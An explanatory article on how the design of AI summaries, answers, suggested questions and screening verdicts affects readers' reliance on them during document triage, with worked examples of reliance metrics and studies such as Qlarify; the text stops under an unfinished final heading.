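# How interface design shapes reliance on AI-generated text in reading and triage

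## Reading and triage with AI-generated text

Many programs for searching and reading documents now use large language models to write text about those documents. A search page may open with a summary of its results, a PDF viewer may offer questions to click on, and a screening tool may mark a paper "reject" before anyone has opened it. Designers decide where the AI text appears on the screen, how much effort it takes to get, and how easily readers can compare it with the original. Researchers in human-computer interaction study how those choices affect what readers ask, check and accept.

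Interface design choices matter most in triage, which means quickly sorting documents into those to read, keep or act on and those to set aside. *Spatial Hypertext and the Practice of Information Triage* (Marshall and Shipman, 1997) describes triage as sorting through relevant materials and organising them for the task at hand. Triage also includes skimming documents to get a sense of their content and judging their worth for the reader's purpose, according to *Patterns of Reading and Organizing Information in Document Triage* (Bae, Marshall and colleagues, 2006).

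### One hour and 100 abstracts

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether text-message reminders help patients keep taking their blood pressure medicine. A database search gives her 100 abstracts, and she has an hour to choose which papers to read in full. If reading an abstract carefully takes a minute and a half, reading them all would take two and a half hours. So she rejects many of the papers by title alone, skims most of the remaining abstracts, and opens a few papers whose abstracts leave out something she needs, such as how many patients took part.

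She makes each of these decisions on partial information. If she keeps a useless paper, she finds out when she reads it, which wastes perhaps twenty minutes. But she will probably never find out that she discarded a paper she needed, because nothing shows it to her again.

Her list is also likely to be longer next year. arXiv is the largest server for preprints, which are papers that authors post without waiting for peer review. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, which Boboris (2026) wrote for arXiv, reports 9,869 submissions for September 2016, 20,569 for September 2024 and 40,363 for September 2026. Monthly submissions took eight years to double, then doubled again in two. At the latest rate, 100 new papers arrive about every 107 minutes. Growth is steepest in the category for artificial intelligence, where submissions rose more than sixfold in two years, according to Avasthi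 (2026), a critic of arXiv's recent policies. Gault (2026), reporting for the news site 404 Media, gives the sixfold figure for all of computer science, which is hard to reconcile with a total that only doubled.

AI tools have caused much of the increase by speeding up both the research and the writing. arXiv allows them if authors disclose their use and the work meets its standards, but Gault quotes a blog post in which arXiv reported more "thin papers of narrow scope" and more dense, AI-written ones. The volunteers who triage submissions before they appear spend much of their time on poor papers from a fairly small share of authors, so good papers can wait days or weeks.

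On October 1, 2026, arXiv therefore limited every author to two submissions a month and three active ones at a time. Boboris calls the limit a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation tools and works out what good practice with AI should be. Submissions still reached a record 42,152 that October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). October has one more day than September, so the daily rate rose by only about 1%. The cap may have slowed the growth, but one month of data is weak evidence. Avasthi objects that the cap makes the amount of science on record depend on how many hours volunteers can spare. Supporters and critics of the cap agree that human reading time is scarce, but limiting authors does little for a researcher who already has 100 abstracts to read.

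The problem also occurs outside science. For *Supporting Business Document Workflows via Collection-Centric Information Foraging with Large Language Models*, Fok, Lipka and colleagues (2024) interviewed twelve people who review contracts, tax documents and company reports for a living. All of them complained of searching for the same few facts in one document after another.

### Five kinds of AI text

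Software makers have answered this demand by adding AI text to the reading interface. *Report on CHIIR 2026 Workshop on Generative AI and Academic Search (GAI&AS)* (Liu, Hoeber and colleagues, 2026) describes the change in academic search. Search systems used to find sources and leave people to evaluate and connect them, but many now also summarise, recommend and answer questions. They do this mostly through five kinds of text, which researchers encounter at different points in their work.

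| Kind of text | What the model receives | What the reader sees | Which decision it can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary | One document or several, often with the reader's search query | A sentence or short paragraph above the results or beside the abstract | Whether to read the abstract or open the paper |
| Highlight | One document, and a question or a list of things to mark, such as aim, method and result | The author's own words, with some passages coloured | Which sentences to read and which to skip |
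| Suggested question | The document, sometimes with the reader's goal and earlier actions | A short question to click on | What to ask about the document |
| Answer | The reader's question, and the document or passages from it | A few sentences or a single value, often with a link to a passage | Whether to look for the fact in the paper itself |
| Include-or-reject verdict | The document and the reader's criteria | A label, sometimes with a reason or a score | Whether the document stays on the list |

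The model's input limits what its text can contain, and the reader often cannot see that limit. In *AI Overviews in Academic Search*, Schott, Silva and colleagues (2026) describe a summary feature they built for a social science search engine and later tried on 30 people. The model receives the catalogue records of the top five results, not the full papers. Its instructions are to write one paragraph of at most five simple sentences, cite every result by a clickable number, and use no outside knowledge. The paragraph reads like an account of five studies. But if a sample size appears only in the body of a paper, a faithful summary cannot include it, and our researcher might take its absence for a fact about the study.

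A summary or an answer written in new words can misstate what the document says. Highlights keep the author's wording, so they cannot introduce a false statement, but they can draw the reader's attention away from the sentence that matters. Suggested questions make at most an implied claim about the document, but they influence what the reader asks and what she never thinks to ask. A verdict influences triage most directly because it proposes the decision itself.

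Real products mix these kinds. Marco, an experimental workspace that Fok and colleagues built in 2024, lets a user summarise a whole collection or ask one question of every document in it. It puts the results in a table with one row per document, highlights text in the originals to help the user check them, and recommends further actions. Asking "How many patients took part?" of 100 abstracts would produce a column of 100 numbers. A researcher who then deletes every row below 50 is treating an answer as a verdict, and one misread number could wrongly exclude a paper.

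### Why cheap text can displace the source

A theory from the 1990s gives a reason to expect that readers will use such text in place of the papers. Pirolli and Card (1995), in *Information Foraging in Information Access Environments*, borrowed it from biologists who study how animals look for food. Its starting point is a formula for the rate *R* at which a forager gains something of value:

R = U / (Tₛ + Tₕ)

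Here *U* is the value gained, Tₛ is the time spent searching, and Tₕ is the time spent handling what the search finds. An animal gains energy, while a reader gains information that helps with the task at hand, so the same paper can be very useful to one reader and useless to another.

Readers have to guess a document's value before reading it, using cues such as a title or a few words of description. In information foraging theory, these cues are called information scent. Pirolli (1997), in *Computational Models of Information Scent-Following in a Very Large Browsable Text Collection*, studied an extreme case, a browser that typically had to convey the content of 100,000 documents in four lines of text. He modelled a user's choice as a comparison between the words of the query and the words on the screen. Pirolli and Card (1999), in *Information foraging*, divided the theory into three parts: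 information scent, which items a forager should pursue (the diet model), and how long to stay in one place (the patch model).

In the diet model, the forager ranks items by profitability, which is expected value divided by handling time, and works down the ranking. She should stop when the next item would lower her average rate of gain. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that reading one of the 100 abstracts takes 1.5 minutes and yields three units of useful information, while opening a paper to check its methods takes five minutes and yields ten. Both yield two units a minute, so opening papers is worthwhile. If an AI answer then becomes available that takes half a minute, including the click, and yields four units, its rate is eight units a minute. A paper still yields more than any one answer, but five minutes of answers yield 40 units, compared with ten from the paper. As long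 as more answers are available, she should stop opening papers, even though the papers are as useful as before.

In the patch model, a forager should leave a patch, here a single paper, once the rate of gain there drops to the average for the whole territory. This rule is the marginal value theorem, which Pirolli and Card took from the biologist Eric Charnov. The richer the territory, the sooner the forager should move on. If AI text raises the average across all 100 documents, the researcher should also spend less time in the papers she does open.

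This arithmetic assumes that the answers are right. If one answer in five is wrong, and each wrong answer makes her lose 20 units because she discards a paper she needed, the average answer is worth 0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 20 = −0.8 units. Unless she checks the answers, she would do better without the feature. But a wrong answer looks just like a right one, and she notices the loss only later, if at all. She therefore still values each answer at about four units and keeps using the feature as before.

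Pirolli and Card expected people to settle for something good enough with limited time and knowledge, rather than calculate an optimum. *Thirty-two Years of Research on Information Foraging Theory*, a later review, finds support for the broader idea that people seek the most information for the least effort. The prediction also assumes that AI text can stand in for the source, and this assumption is weaker. Schott and colleagues point out that people who use academic search engines mostly want the documents themselves. They suggest that a summary may work as a "scent concentrator", which gathers cues from several results so that a reader can decide sooner what to open. If so, AI text could lead readers to the right sources instead of keeping them away. Whether a paragraph of AI text replaces the papers or leads readers to them depends on the reader's task and on design choices, such as whether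 the paragraph links to the papers and how much it leaves for them to add.

### Trust, reliance and automation bias

A researcher who uses AI text instead of the source is relying on it, though she may not trust it much. Trust is an attitude towards a system, which researchers usually measure by questionnaire, while reliance is acting on the system's output. Raees and Papangelis (2026) stress that the two can differ in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, their review of 22 studies. For example, a researcher might rate her screening tool three out of seven for trustworthiness but, with five minutes left, accept its decisions on the last 30 abstracts without reading them. A colleague who rates the tool six but still reads every abstract trusts it more and relies on it less. Using only a trust questionnaire would give the wrong idea of how much either of them relies on the tool.

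Overreliance means accepting AI output that is wrong. Suppose the tool rejects abstract 41 because it misclassified a trial of text messages as a trial of phone calls, and the researcher drops the paper. Underreliance means rejecting output that is right. Suppose the summary of abstract 63 correctly describes a trial with 2,000 patients, but the researcher disbelieves it because the title sounds like an opinion piece, and she sets the paper aside. Appropriate reliance means telling right output from wrong and acting on the difference. Researchers measure it with formulas based on counts of each type of decision.

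A researcher can score well on the task without being able to tell the tool's correct answers from its wrong ones. If the tool is right about 95 of the 100 abstracts and she accepts every answer, she will also be right about 95, but all five errors will get through. Raees and Papangelis describe such a user as merely complying with the system.

They list complacency and automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated recommendation despite evidence against it, among the causes of overreliance. If the screening tool shows only its verdict on abstract 41, and the researcher would have to click to see the text, she has no contrary evidence in front of her to ignore and may overrely simply because checking takes time. If the abstract appears beside the verdict, with "text messages" in its first line, and she reads it and rejects the paper anyway, the time needed to check no longer explains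 much and automation bias is the better explanation. Causes of underreliance include confidence in one's own judgement and algorithm aversion, a readiness to regard a system's advice as inferior.

Which design changes are useful depends on why readers rely on the AI's verdict. If they skip the check because it is slow, a link straight to the relevant passage should help. If they defer to the AI even with the evidence on the screen, faster access to that evidence adds little, and designers have more reason to try an interface that makes readers commit to their own judgement before it shows the verdict.

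## How overreliance and appropriate reliance are measured

To find out why readers accept an AI's verdict and which design would help them, experimenters have to count how often readers follow its advice when it is right and when it is wrong. Asking readers how much they rely on the system is a poor substitute. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who reported relying more on an AI system did follow its advice more often, but their questionnaire scores explained only 18% of the variation in how often they did so.

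The usual formulas require four facts about each decision: the reader's first answer, the AI's advice, the reader's final answer and the correct answer. Suppose the researcher with the 100 abstracts takes part in an experiment. She marks each abstract "keep" or "reject", then sees the AI's advice and can change her answer. Experts have already decided the correct answers.

Her first answer and the AI's are both right on 60 abstracts. Only hers is right on 10, only the AI's is right on 20, and both are wrong on 10. Each abstract has only two possible answers, so they also agree when both are wrong. That makes 70 abstracts on which they agree and 30 on which they disagree. She keeps her answers on the 70. She switches to the AI's answer on 15 of the 20 abstracts where only the AI is right, and keeps her own on 4 of the 10 where only she is right.

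Her final accuracy is therefore 60 + 15 + 4 = 79%. With the AI's help, she did much better than the 70% she would have scored alone, but slightly worse than the 80% she would have scored by copying it every time. A reader who settled every disagreement correctly would have scored 90%. The accuracy figure does not show what she did wrong.

### Agreement, switching and weight of advice

The simplest measure of reliance is the agreement fraction, the share of final decisions that match the AI's. The researcher's agreement fraction is 91%, because she and the AI agreed from the start on 70 abstracts and she switched to its answer on another 21 (15 correctly and 6 incorrectly). The 70 initial agreements don't show reliance, because she reached those answers by herself. The switch fraction excludes them. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) defines it as the number of decisions a user switched to agree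 with the system, divided by the number on which they initially disagreed. Here it is 21/30, or 70%.

Neither fraction depends on the correct answers, so neither measures whether her reliance was appropriate. The switch fraction would still be 70% if all 21 switches had been mistakes.

For numerical answers, researchers use the weight of advice, which measures how far a person moves towards the AI's figure:

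weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |advice − first estimate|

If the researcher guesses that a trial had 200 patients, the AI says 400, and she settles on 350, the weight she gives the advice is 150/200 = 0.75. A weight of 0 means she ignored the advice, and 1 means she adopted it fully. The weight is undefined when her first guess equals the advice. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) applied the formula to estimates people made with help from a language model, and used a threshold to count who relied on the model. A weight of 0.75 counts as reliance if the threshold is 0.5 but not if it is 0.9, so the paper reports results for several thresholds.

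### Ratios for right and wrong advice

In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) proposed two ratios that do take the correct answers into account. Both exclude cases in which the AI repeats what the reader already thought, because nobody can tell whose judgement the reader followed.

Relative AI reliance concerns readers who start out wrong and receive right advice. It is the share of those cases in which they adopt the advice:

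relative AI reliance = 15 / (15 + 5) = 0.75

Relative self-reliance concerns readers who start out right and receive wrong advice. It is the share of those cases in which they resist:

relative self-reliance = 4 / (4 + 6) = 0.40

*Fine-Grained Appropriate Reliance* (2025) treats low relative AI reliance as a sign of underreliance and low relative self-reliance as a sign of overreliance. By that standard, the researcher's bigger problem is overreliance, because she rejected a quarter of the useful corrections but gave up six of the ten answers that only she had right.

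Schemmer and colleagues tried the ratios in a study of 200 people and analysed the results from 199. Each participant judged whether 16 hotel reviews were genuine or fake, first alone and then with advice from a text classifier much simpler than a language model. About half also saw highlights on the words that had influenced the classifier most. The highlights raised relative AI reliance from 30% to 39%, a difference on the edge of statistical significance (p = 0.05). Relative self-reliance changed little, at 72% without highlights and 69% with them. Average trust was also almost the same, at 4.45 and 4.40 on a seven-point scale, so a trust questionnaire would not have detected the change in behaviour. The participants mostly underrelied, unlike the researcher in the example.

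In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples raised relative AI reliance compared with explanations based on features alone, so people benefited more from correct advice. They also lowered relative self-reliance compared with no explanation, so people were hurt more by wrong advice.

A combined score can hide such a trade-off. If advice is right more often than wrong, anything that makes people accept more of it, right and wrong alike, will raise the score. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found that explanations in ordinary language increased appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But participants overrode wrong advice about as often with explanations (37.7%) as without them (40.0%), and the paper warns against concluding that explanations helped them tell right advice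 from wrong.

### Three views of the same decision

Researchers also disagree about which decisions to count. Raees and Papangelis sorted the 22 studies in their review by how each defined appropriate reliance. Ten used the traditional view, which is based only on comparing the advice with the final answer. Ten used Schemmer and colleagues' view, called the appropriateness view in the review, which also requires a first answer that differs from the advice. Two used the dominance view, which depends on whether the technology's influence on the person did good or harm. The table applies all three views to the researcher's 100 decisions.

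| Her first answer | AI's advice | Her final answer | Decisions | Traditional view | Appropriateness view | Dominance view |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | 60 | Appropriate reliance | Not counted | Beneficial reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Right | 15 | Appropriate reliance | Correct AI reliance | Beneficial over-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 5 | Underreliance | Incorrect self-reliance | Detrimental self-reliance |
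| Right | Wrong | Right | 4 | Appropriate reliance | Correct self-reliance | Beneficial self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 6 | Overreliance | Incorrect AI reliance | Detrimental over-reliance |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 10 | Overreliance | Not counted | Detrimental reliance |

In the dominance view, "over-reliance" means any switch from one's own answer to the AI's, so it can be beneficial. Under other definitions, it always means accepting incorrect AI output.

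The bottom row affects the overreliance rate most. On those ten abstracts, the researcher made the same mistake as the AI before she saw its verdict. If they count as overreliance, she accepted 16 of the 20 wrong verdicts (80%), while excluding them leaves 6 of 10 (60%). Raees and Papangelis also list a formula that divides the six harmful switches by all 30 disagreements, which gives 20%. Two papers could therefore report overreliance of 80% and 20% for the same behaviour.

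Twenty of the 22 studies in the review tested novices, mostly crowd workers, and only two tested people with expertise in the subject or in AI. Seven simulated the AI instead of running a real one. Professional screeners have more knowledge to check a verdict against and more to lose from a mistake, so a relative self-reliance of 0.40 among crowd workers might greatly underestimate theirs. It might also be an overestimate if long experience with a mostly accurate tool has taught them to stop checking, and the reviewed studies provide little evidence either way.

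### Answering before the advice or beside it

In a sequential design, participants make a decision, see the AI's advice, and then decide again. In a concurrent design, they see the advice from the start and decide only once. Of the 22 studies, 20 used a sequential design and four used a concurrent one; some used both.

Sequential designs are the most common because the switch fraction, the weight of advice and Schemmer and colleagues' ratios all require the answer a participant gives before seeing the advice. These designs are less realistic, since a screening tool that puts "reject" beside an abstract shows its advice whether or not the reader has formed an opinion. Making readers answer first may change how they treat the advice, and it also guarantees that they have read the abstract at least once. High relative self-reliance in a sequential experiment might therefore disappear in a product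 that shows the advice immediately.

A concurrent design, in which participants see the AI's advice from the start, is realistic but doesn't record their unaided first answers. Experimenters can still measure accuracy, agreement with the AI, and how often people accept right and wrong advice. They can also give the same abstracts to a second group without AI to estimate how many people would have been right unaided. That comparison works for averages, but experimenters can't use it to identify which participants abandoned a correct answer.

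### Ability to discriminate and willingness to accept

Researchers can also analyze reliance with signal detection theory, using only how often people accept right advice and how often they accept wrong advice. Psychologists developed the theory to study tasks such as spotting a blip on a radar screen. An operator who reports a blip on every sweep never misses an aircraft, however poor her eyesight. The theory therefore distinguishes between how well people can tell two things apart and how readily they say yes in general.

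For AI advice, saying yes means accepting it. The AI was right about 80 abstracts, and the researcher's final answer matched its advice on 75 of them, or 93.75%. It was wrong about 20, and she matched it on 16, or 80%. The theory converts each percentage into a position on a normal curve, written *z*, and takes the difference:

d′ = z(0.9375) − z(0.80) ≈ 1.53 − 0.84 = 0.69

A d′ of 0 would mean that she accepted right and wrong advice equally often. With a d′ of 0.69, she would pick the right verdict about 69% of the time when shown one right and one wrong verdict side by side. The measure of bias is the average of the two *z* values with its sign reversed, here about −1.19. Zero would mean no bias, and negative values mean a bias toward accepting, so she has a strong bias to accept.

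Part of that apparent ability is her knowledge of the subject, since she had already reached the right answer on her own for 60 of the 75 abstracts where she accepted right advice. On the 30 abstracts where her initial answer differed from the advice, she accepted 75% of the right advice and 60% of the wrong advice, a d′ of only 0.42.

A bias to accept is not necessarily a fault either, because the AI is right four times out of five. Under the theory's standard assumptions, a reader with a d′ of 0.69 who wanted to make as many correct decisions as possible would accept about 99% of right advice and 95% of wrong advice. She would be correct just over 80% of the time, compared with the researcher's 79%, but would look even more overreliant.

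### A benchmark for the best possible reader

Whether the researcher relies on the AI too much or too little thus depends on what a better reader would do with the same information. In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) make that comparison explicit. They define the reliance level as the probability that a person follows the AI when the two disagree, which is 70% for the researcher. They then compare her score with three others.

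The baseline is the score from always following the AI or always following the human, whichever is better overall, which here is 80. The benchmark is the score of a rational decision-maker who sees each case and both recommendations, and knows how likely each recommendation is to be right. If the abstracts contain enough clues to settle every disagreement, the benchmark is 90. The last comparison is with a rational decision-maker who must follow the AI as often as the researcher did, in 21 of the 30 disagreements. That person would follow it in the 20 cases where it is right and in one where it is wrong, and score 60 + 20 + 9 = 89.

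These scores divide the researcher's shortfall into two losses, each as a fraction of the ten points between baseline and benchmark:

reliance loss = (90 − 89) / (90 − 80) = 0.1

discrimination loss = (89 − 79) / (90 − 80) = 1.0

She follows the AI about as often as she should, but in the wrong cases. Helping her recognise which verdicts are wrong could recover ten points, while urging her to trust the AI less would recover at most one.

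The framework also explains a contradiction in earlier research. Many studies infer underreliance when a person with AI does better than the person alone but worse than the AI alone, as the researcher does. Yet the same studies may find that most individual errors come from accepting wrong advice, which is overreliance. Both descriptions can fit the same person. A reliance level of 70% would be too low if the abstracts held no clue about who was right, because the best policy would be to follow the AI in every disagreement. If the abstracts held enough clues to settle every case, the best level would be 20/30, or about 67%, so 70% would be slightly too high.

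In practice nobody knows exactly how much the documents reveal, so Guo and colleagues estimate a range for the benchmark. For the upper end, they assume every document is fully informative. For the lower end, they group similar cases and work out the best choice for each group. The benchmark of 90 in the example is an upper-end estimate.

Guo and colleagues reanalysed three older experiments, none of which tested a current language model. In a 2021 experiment by Bansal and colleagues, people answered questions from a law school admission test with AI help. Bansal and colleagues suspected that explanations had failed to improve results because they caused overreliance. Guo and colleagues found that people followed the AI too often, but that this reduced their performance only slightly. Most of the lost performance came from following it on the wrong questions. In a 2019 experiment by Lai and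 Tan on fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that even a perfect decision-maker would have gained little from their opinions, so the experiment had little chance of showing people and AI doing better together than the AI alone.

The third case, a 2021 study by Fogliato and colleagues, compared concurrent and sequential designs. People predicted whether a defendant would be arrested again, either with the AI's prediction in view or before seeing it. Fogliato and colleagues found no clear difference in accuracy. In the reanalysis, people who answered first had a lower reliance loss but a slightly higher discrimination loss. Answering first brought their use of the AI closer to the best overall level but did not make them better at choosing when to follow it.

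### When a missed paper costs more than a needless read

The calculations so far weight all mistakes equally, but in triage, missing a relevant paper is usually worse for the researcher than reading an irrelevant one. Guo and colleagues' framework can account for this difference because the experimenter can assign a different payoff to each outcome.

Suppose missing a relevant paper is as bad as reading five irrelevant ones, and let *p* be the probability that a paper belongs on the list. Counting one needless read as a loss of 1, the expected loss is 5*p* from rejecting the paper and 1 − *p* from keeping it. The reader should keep it when 5*p* is greater than 1 − *p*, or when *p* is above one in six. If the two errors were equally bad, the threshold would be one in two.

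Now suppose the 30 disagreements divide evenly: the AI labels 15 papers "keep" that she labels "reject", and 15 the other way round. The AI is right on 10 of the 15 in each group. If she always follows the AI, she misses five papers and does five needless reads. Counting each missed paper as five needless reads, that totals 5 × 5 + 5 = 30. If she instead keeps every disputed paper, she misses none and does 15 needless reads, for a total of 15. Following the AI is better only if a missed paper counts as fewer than two needless reads.

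The reader would score worse on the standard measures if she took the AI's "keep" verdicts at face value and double-checked its "reject" verdicts, even though she had good reason to do so. Her accuracy would fall to 75% and her relative AI reliance to 0.50, because she would overrule ten correct rejections. An experimenter who looked only at those figures would call her underreliant.

### Why free text breaks the measures

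Every formula above requires the AI to give a single answer that is either right or wrong. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) explains that summaries and written answers do not fit these formulas. Suppose a summary correctly reports that a trial had 2,000 patients but wrongly adds that the reminders worked. The researcher keeps the paper because the trial was large and never thinks about the result. She has relied on the correct part of the summary and ignored the wrong part, so a single entry in a table of right and wrong answers cannot describe her reliance.

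The reader's own first answer is also missing. She can guess "keep" or "reject" before seeing the AI's verdict, but she is unlikely to write her own summary of each abstract to compare with the AI's. In a conversation, there may be no single point at which she accepts the AI's advice. An early answer may influence which question she asks next, so that by the end she cannot say which ideas were hers. Ibrahim and colleagues add that a model can give arguments for both sides, and that a reader may agree with its arguments but reject its recommendation.

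One remedy is to split the text into smaller pieces, so that each judgement can be scored as right or wrong. *Fine-Grained Appropriate Reliance* divided each task into three sub-facts, had participants judge all three, and compared their judgements with experts'. However, this method makes people examine claims they would normally skip.

Ibrahim and colleagues suggest judging outcomes instead, so that a person overrelies if she uses the AI and fails to reach her goal. For the researcher, that could mean checking a month later whether her review omitted an important trial. Outcomes matter more than clicks, but they take longer to observe and have many causes. For example, she might miss the trial because the database search never returned it.

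### What edits, clicks and reading time can show

Outcomes are slow to measure, so many researchers study the traces people leave while they work. *TraceMind*, a 2026 study by Mei, Cai and colleagues, tested how much several of these traces reveal. In the study, 62 people aged 18 to 30 wrote an announcement or a roommate advertisement with GPT-5.4, a language model. Software then split each finished text into single statements and gave its writer four-option questions about them. The researchers call a correct answer "information uptake", meaning that the writer knows what a statement in the text says, which is different from the uptake of a suggestion.

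Participants recognised 74% of the 1,187 statements they were ready to send out in their own names. Blind guessing would be right a quarter of the time, so they probably knew about two-thirds of the statements.

Unchanged acceptance, or how often people keep AI text word for word, is the easiest measure of reliance to collect, and an experiment on clarifying questions used it. People who keep a sentence unchanged may have read it, checked it and found it correct. Mei and colleagues found that participants recognised statements they had copied exactly about as often as those they had reworded (73.7% and 74.5%).

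Later edits are more informative. Recognition was 67.7% for statements that participants never edited in the draft, 76.3% after one round of editing and 79.4% after repeated revision. Editing may have made people read more closely, or they may have edited what they had already noticed. The size of an edit is a poor guide to its importance. Ibrahim and colleagues propose measuring the distance between drafts and final texts, but correcting "2,000 patients" to "200 patients" removes only a zero and a comma, while polishing the style of a false sentence can change most of its words.

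Ibrahim and colleagues also recommend recording whether people open sources. A reader who accepts nearly every answer without opening a source may be overrelying, even if the answers happen to be right, or she may know the subject well enough to recognise a correct answer. Opening a source doesn't prove that she checked the answer, since she may want the paper for another purpose or only glance at the first page. She may also open it because she already doubted the answer. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, people who used the underlying evidence more tended to report relying on the AI less.

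Reading time has a similar weakness, because software records how long text is on the screen, not whether anyone is looking at it. A long pause on an abstract might mean careful reading, confusion or an interruption. In the *TraceMind* data, statements that stayed visible for longer were more familiar to the writers on average. Among these statements, however, recognition was 81.8% where the writers had also revisited, clicked or revised a lot, and 75.3% where they had done little of this.

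Combining traces works better than any of them alone. Mei and colleagues trained a model on pointer movements, edits, copying and returns to earlier text. Given one statement that a writer recognised and one that a writer did not, the model ranked them correctly about 81% of the time, compared with 62% for a model that used conventional counts such as viewing time, clicks and scrolling. Writers' confidence also tracked their accuracy. They were right 92% of the time when most confident and 10% when least confident, although they gave a third of all wrong answers with high confidence.

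These results come from writing tasks, where people work on a single text for 20 minutes, and triage leaves far fewer traces per document. Recognition is also a low standard, because a researcher could remember perfectly that a summary said "2,000 patients" without ever finding out that the paper says 200.

### When errors are rare

Planted errors avoid much of this ambiguity, because the experimenter knows which statements are false and can see who catches them. Choosing how many to plant is difficult. Schemmer and colleagues' classifier judged 86% of hotel reviews correctly, so it would have made about two errors in 16 reviews. They instead selected reviews so that its advice was wrong half the time. This gave them enough wrong advice to analyse, but people who see an error in every second answer may behave very differently from people who see one a week.

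Suppose the researcher's screening tool at work is wrong about only 3% of abstracts. Signal detection theory predicts that her behaviour will differ greatly from her behaviour in an experiment where half the advice is wrong, even if her ability stays the same. A reader with a d′ of 0.69 who wants to make as many correct decisions as possible should reject about 64% of wrong advice when half of all advice is wrong, but practically none when only 3% is wrong, because nearly all her objections would then be false alarms. An experiment with 50% errors could therefore show that most readers catch most mistakes, while the same readers could let almost every mistake through at work. She should stay more suspicious if missing a paper would have serious consequences, but when errors are rare she gets little practice at catching them and little reward for checking.

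Research on visual search supports the prediction. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), people looked for tools among other objects. They missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Wolfe and colleagues (2007) traced the effect to people becoming less ready to say "yes", with no loss of ability to tell the images apart. Brief retraining sessions with frequent targets and full feedback helped people stay alert afterwards.

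*If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013) found that even experts miss more cancers when cancer is rare. Over nine months, the researchers added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal work of a hospital screening service. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a session where half showed cancer, they missed 12%.

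A reader who checks a sentence against its source can often settle whether it is correct, whereas a radiologist looking for a tumour may examine a faint shadow and remain unsure. But readers have to suspect an error before they open the source, and they are less suspicious when errors are rare. Ibrahim and colleagues add that errors become harder to notice as models improve, because the surrounding text is more convincing. A crude planted error, such as a summary of the wrong paper, may be much easier to catch than the mistakes a current model makes by itself.

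The mammogram experiment suggests that a more realistic test would mix known errors into ordinary work, rarely enough that people do not come to expect them. At an error rate of 3%, seeing how readers handle 50 wrong verdicts takes about 1,700 decisions, or 17 lists as long as the researcher's.

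## Which suggested questions readers use

Most studies of suggested questions measure uptake, meaning how often readers use a suggestion. The formulas for appropriate reliance do not apply, because a suggested question cannot be right or wrong in the way a verdict can. Software can count uptake from click logs, but the count does not show whether a reader already had the question in mind or clicked because the button was there.

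Much of the evidence about reading comes from Qlarify, an experimental interface for the abstracts of scientific papers, which Fok, Chang and colleagues describe in *Recursively Expandable Abstracts for Directed Information Retrieval over Scientific Papers* (2023). They built it with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Later models have far surpassed these, so Qlarify's error rate is out of date, but the findings on how people used its buttons may be less so.

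### From an underlined phrase to an answer

Fok and colleagues based Qlarify's buttons on questions that seven researchers raised while reading abstracts. The researchers wanted definitions of terms, concrete examples (such as which three baselines a paper used), more detail, and the authors' reasons for their choices.

Suppose the researcher with the 100 abstracts opens one that says patients received "tailored messages". GPT-4 has already looked through the abstract for vague or technical phrases. For each phrase, the software tried requesting more detail from the full paper and dropped the phrase if it found no answer. The remaining phrases are underlined in blue.

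When a reader clicks on "tailored messages", a palette of four buttons opens above the phrase. Three are the same for every phrase: Define, Expand and Why. The fourth shows a question GPT-4 wrote for this phrase, such as "How did the authors tailor the messages?" The reader can also highlight any other words in the abstract to get the same palette.

When a reader picks a question, the software retrieves the 12 three-sentence passages from the full paper that are closest to it in meaning. GPT-3.5 then uses them to write an answer of at most three sentences. The answer opens inside the abstract, indented below the sentence she clicked, and contains underlined phrases that let her ask further questions. A quotation button shows the paragraph of the paper most similar to the answer, and from there she can open the PDF at that paragraph.

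### Who clicked what

In the first of three studies, nine researchers each spent 25 minutes browsing abstracts chosen to match their interests while thinking aloud. They asked roughly 21 questions each. For the second, Fok and colleagues put Qlarify online during a 2023 database conference and for two weeks afterward, and 275 people tried it. They asked 3.3 questions on average, and half asked two or fewer.

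In the third study, twelve researchers, most of them doctoral students, used three interfaces to make shortlists of conference papers for a seminar, with 15 minutes for each. One offered only abstracts and PDFs, another added a blank box for questions about the paper, and the third was Qlarify. By then the designers had removed the Why button and let readers type over the model's question.

| Share of questions | Interviews (9 people) | Conference (275 people) | Comparison (12 people) |
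|---|---|---|---|
| Began from an underlined phrase | 77.5% | 80.4% | 72% |
| Used the model-written question | 40.1% | 11.8% | 38.9% |
| Used Expand | 22.5% | 41.6% | 27.2% |
| Used Define | 23.5% | 31.5% | 22.8% |
| Used Why | 13.9% | 15.1% | Not offered |
| Used the reader's own wording | Not offered | Not offered | 11.1% |
| Asked about an earlier answer | 58% | 27.7% | 30.3% |

The underlined phrases were popular everywhere. The model-written questions were not: at the conference, 88.2% of questions came from the three fixed buttons.

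In the comparison, people asked 15.0 questions on average with Qlarify and 9.6 with the blank box (p = 0.02). They asked about roughly the same number of abstracts, 5.0 and 4.7, so they asked more about each one with Qlarify. Out of 15 minutes, they had a PDF open for about nine without AI, four and a half with the blank box, and just under three and a half with Qlarify. Most of that drop came with the blank box, so being able to get answers mattered more here than having questions suggested. Information foraging theory predicts that people will substitute answers for reading when answers become easier to get.

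This comparison cannot isolate the effect of suggestions because, unlike the blank box, Qlarify also replaced typing with clicking, put answers inside the abstract and linked them to evidence. No one graded the shortlists, so the study does not show whether the extra questions led to better choices of papers.

### Why the model-written question did well in one place and badly in another

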